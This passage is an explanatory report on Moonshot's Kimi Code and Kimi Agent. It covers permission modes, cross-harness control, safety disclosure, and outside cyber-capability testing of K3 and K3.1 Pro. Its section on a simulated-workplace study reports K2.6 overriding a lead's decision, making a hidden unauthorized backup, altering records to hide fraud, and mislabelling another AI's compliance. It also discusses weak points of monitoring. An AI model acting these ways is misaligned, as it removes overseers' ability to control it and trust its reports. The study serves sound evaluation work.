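Moonshot kept the test's repositories out of its mid-training data, but it could not control what was in Qwen's earlier training data. This is less of a problem for the table above, where every model starts from the same Qwen and has the same exposure, than for Moonshot's comparison of Kimi-Dev with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49.0%.

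### One bug fix in Kimi Code

Kimi Code is a harness that runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. It has had a desktop version since September 2026. Subscribers can use it with K3.1 Pro and other Moonshot models.

Suppose an online shop applies a discount twice at checkout, and a programmer asks Kimi Code to fix it. The agent searches the code for "discount", reads two files, edits one and runs the tests. Finally it clears out a folder of old test results with `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. How often it has to stop depends on the permission mode, as Moonshot AI's *Interaction and input* explains:

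| Step | Always Ask (default) | Ask When Needed ("yolo") | Never Ask ("auto") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read the code | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the file | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Delete the folder with `rm -rf` | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Ask the programmer a question | Can ask | Can ask | Never asks |

In Always Ask mode, the programmer can approve one edit or all similar actions for the rest of the session. In Ask When Needed mode, the agent still asks before opening sensitive files, such as those that hold passwords or login keys. In Never Ask mode, it opens them without asking. It also doesn't stop if the bug report is ambiguous, for example about whether members should get a second discount, but picks an interpretation and carries on.

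Plan mode is a separate setting that works alongside all three. The agent studies the code, proposes a fix and waits for the programmer to approve, reject or revise it. While it plans, its editing tools can write only to the plan file. But shell commands follow the ordinary permission rules, and Moonshot AI's *Built-in tools* acknowledges that a command could still change other files before anyone approves the plan. In Always Ask mode the programmer would see a request first, but in the other two modes an ordinary command would run without one.

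Moonshot has changed these rules often. The following changes come from Moonshot AI's *What's New* (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Changelog* (2026):

- **2 September:** Never Ask began to block dangerous commands such as `rm -rf` outright.
- **4 September:** Moonshot removed that block.
- **18 September:** Ask When Needed stopped asking about commands that the harness can't analyze before they run.
- **21 October:** the setting that turns off the dangerous-command check began to turn off all the built-in confirmation checks.
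- **28 October:** plans began to wait for the user's review in every mode. Never Ask had been approving them automatically.
- **25 November:** Always Ask stopped asking about shell commands that the harness can prove are read-only.

The September changes made the two looser modes riskier. The harness checks the text of a command for danger, but a command can build part of its instructions while it runs. Ask When Needed now allows such commands, even though the harness can't determine what they will do.

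A programmer who wants a firm limit can write a deny rule, which overrides rules that allow an action or require approval for it. Deny rules matter most when a script runs Kimi Code unattended. According to Moonshot AI's *kimi Command*, such runs use the "auto" policy by default, but deny rules still apply. The changelog for 12 November lists a bug fix that makes the harness apply rules from the user's configuration file when a session starts. Anyone who relied on such rules in an older version should check whether they worked.

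Moonshot has also limited when Kimi Code uses sub-agents. It trained K2.5 to create them without being told to, but since 25 October Kimi Code has handled tasks directly unless the user's message or settings call for delegation. Swarms start only when the user turns on swarm mode.

### How a Kimi model works inside Claude Code

Claude Code is also a harness. It normally sends its requests to Anthropic's models, but a user can change the address. Moonshot's servers accept requests in Anthropic's format, the Messages API. (An API is an agreed form in which programs exchange requests.) With the discount bug, the exchange goes like this:

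1. The programmer describes the bug. Claude Code sends the description to Moonshot's address, along with its standing instructions and a list of its tools.
2. The Kimi model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read the checkout file.
3. Claude Code checks the request against its own permission rules and asks the programmer if they require it.
4. Claude Code reads the file on the programmer's computer and sends the contents to Moonshot as the next message.
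5. The Kimi model asks for an edit, then a test run, and the cycle repeats until it has nothing more to request.

Claude Code can run a tool call from any company's model, as long as the call has the right format. The format only lets Claude Code and the model exchange messages, so the model still has to choose sensible tools and fill in their inputs correctly. Moonshot trained K2 to do this using thousands of different tools.

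The user has to change three main settings: the address, the access key and the model names. Moonshot AI's document *Claude Code* lists several model names because Claude Code uses different models for the main conversation, sub-agents and background jobs such as writing titles. If the user changes only some of these names, the jobs that use the others fail. The user should also set the context limit to match the Kimi model's. Choosing "medium" effort in Claude Code gives "high" effort on K3.1 Pro. The status screen may still show the name of a Claude model when a Kimi model is running, so Moonshot tells users to check the address instead.

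Programmers were connecting Claude Code to K2 in July 2025, the month Moonshot released the model. Codex took longer because it uses a different format, OpenAI's Responses API. In an earlier guide, Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API in Codex*, users sent Codex's requests through a compatibility tool. According to Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API in Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the company announced on 7 September 2026 that its API now accepts both formats, so Claude Code and Codex can connect to it directly. Codex users still can't send video to a Kimi model this way.

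Kimi Code can also run models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and since October it has been able to import recent sessions from Claude Code and Codex.

### Who controls what

Mixing products like this divides control between companies:

| Combination | Chooses the next action | Applies the permission rules | Receives the code sent as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi model in Kimi Code | Kimi model | Moonshot's harness | Moonshot |
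| Kimi model in Claude Code | Kimi model | Anthropic's harness | Moonshot |
| Claude model in Kimi Code | Claude model | Moonshot's harness | Anthropic or another host |

If a Kimi model outputs a command to delete a folder, the harness determines whether it runs. Kimi Code's Never Ask mode runs the command unless the user has written a rule against it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's permission modes apply, and Anthropic states that deny rules block an action in every mode, even the one that bypasses permission prompts. A programmer who switches harnesses can't assume that the old rules still apply, even with the same model.

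Permission rules also do little to keep code private. They mostly guard against changes to the computer, and Kimi Code's default mode lets the agent read ordinary files without asking. Whatever it reads can go to the model's host as context. A company that chooses Claude Code because it trusts Anthropic with its code would send that code to Moonshot once it changes the address. It could avoid this by running an open-weight Kimi model on its own machines, but K3 is too large for most programmers to run themselves.

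### Where coding ability stands

Moonshot's general models soon overtook Kimi-Dev. The September 2025 version of K2 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, about 20 points more than Kimi-Dev in the same type of harness. Moonshot says that K3 outperforms Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that K3.1 Pro is substantially better still at coding.

Newer tests are also quickly becoming less useful. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and it says frontier models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A programmer choosing a tool also needs to know how a model performs in a particular harness. Moonshot warns that K3.1 Pro may behave differently when a proxy tool translates its messages, so a score from one setup may not apply to another.

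## What can users and outside evaluators see, stop and test?

Kimi Code's permission modes let a programmer decide in advance which actions need approval. Kimi Agent, the web product that began as OK Computer, has fewer documented controls, and published accounts conflict on what its users can see.

### Watching and stopping Kimi Agent

The AI Agent Index, an academic project that documents 30 prominent agents, rates each one on a five-level scale according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At level 1 the user directs the work, and at level 5 the user only watches. The index puts OK Computer at level 3, where the agent plans and acts for long stretches and the user, as a consultant, answers its questions, gives feedback or takes the result.

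According to the entry, the user could pause or stop OK Computer at any time, and could open its to-do list and intermediate files. But the record of its actions was very short. It listed the web pages the agent had searched and when the agent updated the to-do list or created a file, but didn't include the model's reasoning.

The index covers products as they stood at the end of 2025. By August 2026, Moonshot AI said on its help page that users could watch the agent's reasoning live, along with its tool calls, the websites it visits and the intermediate steps of its code. Moonshot probably added this after the index team checked, since it had replaced the underlying model several times by then. The page doesn't specify whether users see the full reasoning or a summary.

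The difference matters for mistakes that produce no error message, like the misread dates in the shop owner's sales figures. The owner couldn't spot that mistake from a log entry that reads "created a file", but might spot it from a line of reasoning about date formats, if they were reading at the time.

The help page doesn't explain how to approve a step or stop a task. The product may still have a stop button, and it's worth looking for before starting a long job.

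The index found no public information on whether OK Computer identifies itself as an AI to people other than its users, such as the owners of the websites it visits. Of the 30 agents in the index, 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

### What Moonshot discloses about safety

The index found very little about how Moonshot tests or contains OK Computer. The totals in the right-hand column come from the accompanying paper, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

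| Public information | OK Computer | All 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None found | 15 refer to one |
| Sandboxing | None found | 9 document it |
| Internal safety results | None found | 25 disclose none |
| Third-party testing | None found | 23 have no information |
| Program for reporting security flaws | None found | 18 have one |
| Pause or stop control | Yes | 20 document one |
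| Detailed record with visible reasoning | No | 10 provide one |

The team wrote "None" when it could confirm that something didn't exist, and "None found" when it found no public information. So Moonshot may have run safety tests on OK Computer and kept the results private. Some form of sandboxing seems likely, because the agent runs programs on Moonshot's own servers. But without a public description, customers can't tell what any sandbox blocks, and researchers have no claim to check.

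The index team worked from public documents and demos and did not test how the agents behave. The team searched in Mandarin as well as English, and two native Chinese speakers reviewed its coverage of safety frameworks, so a simple language gap is unlikely to explain the result. The team also gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but developers of only 4 of the 30 agents sent substantive comments.

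Moonshot tied with Manus for the least disclosure on the index's safety fields, with information in only one of eight. That field seems to be about capability rather than safety, since the entry lists "only demos" under benchmark performance. Missing information is normal in this industry, and 135 of the index's 240 safety fields (56%) are empty. But chat agents as a group had information in more than half of their fields, and Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight.

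Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, so Moonshot's lack of one may partly reflect local practice, though five agents are too few to conclude much about a country.

OK Computer's low disclosure score shows that outsiders had little information about the agent, not that it is dangerous. Staufer and colleagues list Claude Code among the eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns, and they found none for OK Computer. OK Computer may be more secure, or fewer researchers may have examined it.

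### Outside tests of K3's hacking ability

In July 2026, two government bodies tested K3, one of the models behind the products, days before Moonshot released its weights. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported their results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber work. How much this matters depends on how good the model is at such work, and here K3 was well behind the leading US models:

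| Test | K3 | GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The simulated network tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in 6 and 7.

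The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A success rate of one in ten is still a concern, because an attacker can try again. But the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that was built in deliberately.

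The institutes turned off the US models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have safeguards on. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, not how much help an ordinary user could get from each one, and K3 may look worse by that second measure. The institutes call the results preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

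A second outside test had similar results. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that K3 may be closing the gap with the best closed models on some long tasks, but that those models keep a clear lead on the hardest ones. It attributes their lead less to security knowledge than to their ability to recover from setbacks and finish what they start. If that is right, K3's weakness may not last, because Moonshot trains its models heavily for this kind of persistence.

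### How K2.6 behaved in simulated workplaces

An agent can also cause trouble without being told to. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* by placing models from several companies in fictional jobs. Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot's, supported the work and employs two of the researchers. The paper also reports serious failures in Anthropic's models.

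In one scenario, the agent is working on a research project and has objected to a planned experiment, but the project lead decides to go ahead. In 10 of 20 runs, K2.6 delayed or changed the work without authorization and told the team. In 1 run, it made an unauthorized backup and did not mention it.

An agent that intervenes openly still fails, because the decision wasn't its to make, but the team knows what happened and can reverse it. If it intervenes covertly, people believe it did what they asked. Most of the models tested intervened openly at least sometimes. Apart from K2.6, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly, in 11 of 20 runs.

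Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. Twenty runs can show that a behavior recurs, but they are too few to compare how often it happens in different models. K2.6 had one covert run in 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 24%. The researchers also deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might fail more often in a scenario adjusted to it. A model that detects a test may also behave differently in real use.

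In another scenario, the user was hiding financial misconduct. In 17 of 20 runs, K2.6 altered company records in ways that could conceal the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so equally often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Permission prompts and stop buttons don't protect against this, because the user who controls them wants the records changed.

Both scenarios tested K2.6 in the researchers' own simulation. Kimi Agent gives the model different instructions and tools, so the rates there could be higher or lower.

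### Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot at least partly addressed the hacking problem when it launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from parts of its training, including some reinforcement learning environments, and kept the general programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision with growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that push the absolute frontier of cyber capability.

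Changing the training makes more sense for an open-weight model than adding a filter. A filter on Moonshot's servers doesn't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere, and as the news site Forkast points out, users can quickly remove safeguards from weights they have downloaded. Adding a skill the model never learned is harder, though someone with suitable data and enough computing power could try.

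On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a comparable version without the safeguards. The reduction is modest because the restricted model still succeeds on about four tasks in five, although it fails twice as often.

Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro is much better at cyber tasks than K3. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the firm's Cyber Index, compared with 41% for K3, and 95% on another test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, compared with 58%.

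Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with what it would have been without the cuts, and Artificial Analysis compared it with the previous model. Imagine a single test on which K3 scores 60, an unrestricted K3.1 Pro would score 90, and the released version scores 80. The safeguards cost 10 points, and the new model is still 20 points more capable than the old one. (The real tests differ, so their scores can't go on one scale like this.)

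The likely reason for the rise is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skills. An agent that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why it failed will also get better at finding flaws. Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 13% to 67% in K3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of practical computing tasks. Moonshot kept the training that produces such gains, so it could slow the growth of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability but was unlikely to stop it.

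This makes Moonshot's aim hard to judge. A model can be far more capable than K3 without surpassing the strongest closed models. But a score of 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA leaves little room for improvement on that test.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the cuts unusually frank for a launch post, and noted that nobody outside the company could then check the figures. Outsiders have been able to test the released model since its weights came out in November, but to check the 9.5-point reduction they would also need the unrestricted version and Moonshot's internal test.

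### Does more autonomy mean less oversight?

A simple argument is that products like Moonshot's weaken human control. Agents ask for fewer approvals, so people have fewer chances to prevent a mistake. Runs last longer, so more can go wrong before anyone looks. Sub-agents work in parallel, faster than a person can follow. Anyone can also run the open weights where Moonshot can't monitor or stop them.

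Except in unattended runs, Kimi Code asks for approval by default, so users have to turn this protection off deliberately. More approval requests aren't always better. Someone who has approved 50 harmless test runs probably won't read the 51st request closely. Staufer and colleagues found that some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. An agent that asks three times, each time before something irreversible, may be under better control than one that asks a hundred times. Moonshot's help page, however, doesn't identify any actions that require approval in Kimi Agent.

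Long runs and swarms are harder to defend, even though Moonshot shows users the agent's steps. K2.6's swarm can take 4,000 steps, which would take about 11 hours to read at ten seconds each. Most people will look at the result and consult the log only if something seems wrong.

A second model could read the log instead, but Lynch and colleagues found that models aren't always reliable reviewers. They asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions, and told them the labels would affect future training. K2.6 gave the wrong label 14.4% of the time, and several Claude models did so in most cases. With stricter instructions, error rates mostly fell to around zero for models from companies other than Anthropic. Automated review can therefore work, but someone has to test the reviewing model. The researchers also treat a model's written reasoning with caution, because it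 may not reflect what led to an action.

A stop button limits further damage only if someone notices the problem in time. A run can last up to five days, and the user will be asleep for much of that time. Stopping also can't undo what the agent has already done, which matters most for Kimi Work because it can access the user's own files and accounts. The index's finding that users can stop OK Computer at any time predates Agent Swarm, so it doesn't establish how quickly a stop reaches 300 sub-agents.

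Open weights let researchers test a model without Moonshot's permission and repeat the test later on the same files, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time. They made it possible for *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) to compare K3 on Moonshot's own service, with its filter active, to the official weights on another company's servers without a filter. But the audit also turned off the model's reasoning in the second setup, so any difference between the two can't be attributed to the filter alone.

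Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that an open-weight release can leave the training data and the model's development history opaque. The index lists OK Computer as closed source, so outsiders can examine the model but not the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions.

Testing also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The UK and US institutes published their findings on K3 four days before its weights were due, and Moonshot released them anyway. If a researcher now finds a serious problem in K3, Moonshot can fix the version on its own servers, but everyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the old one.
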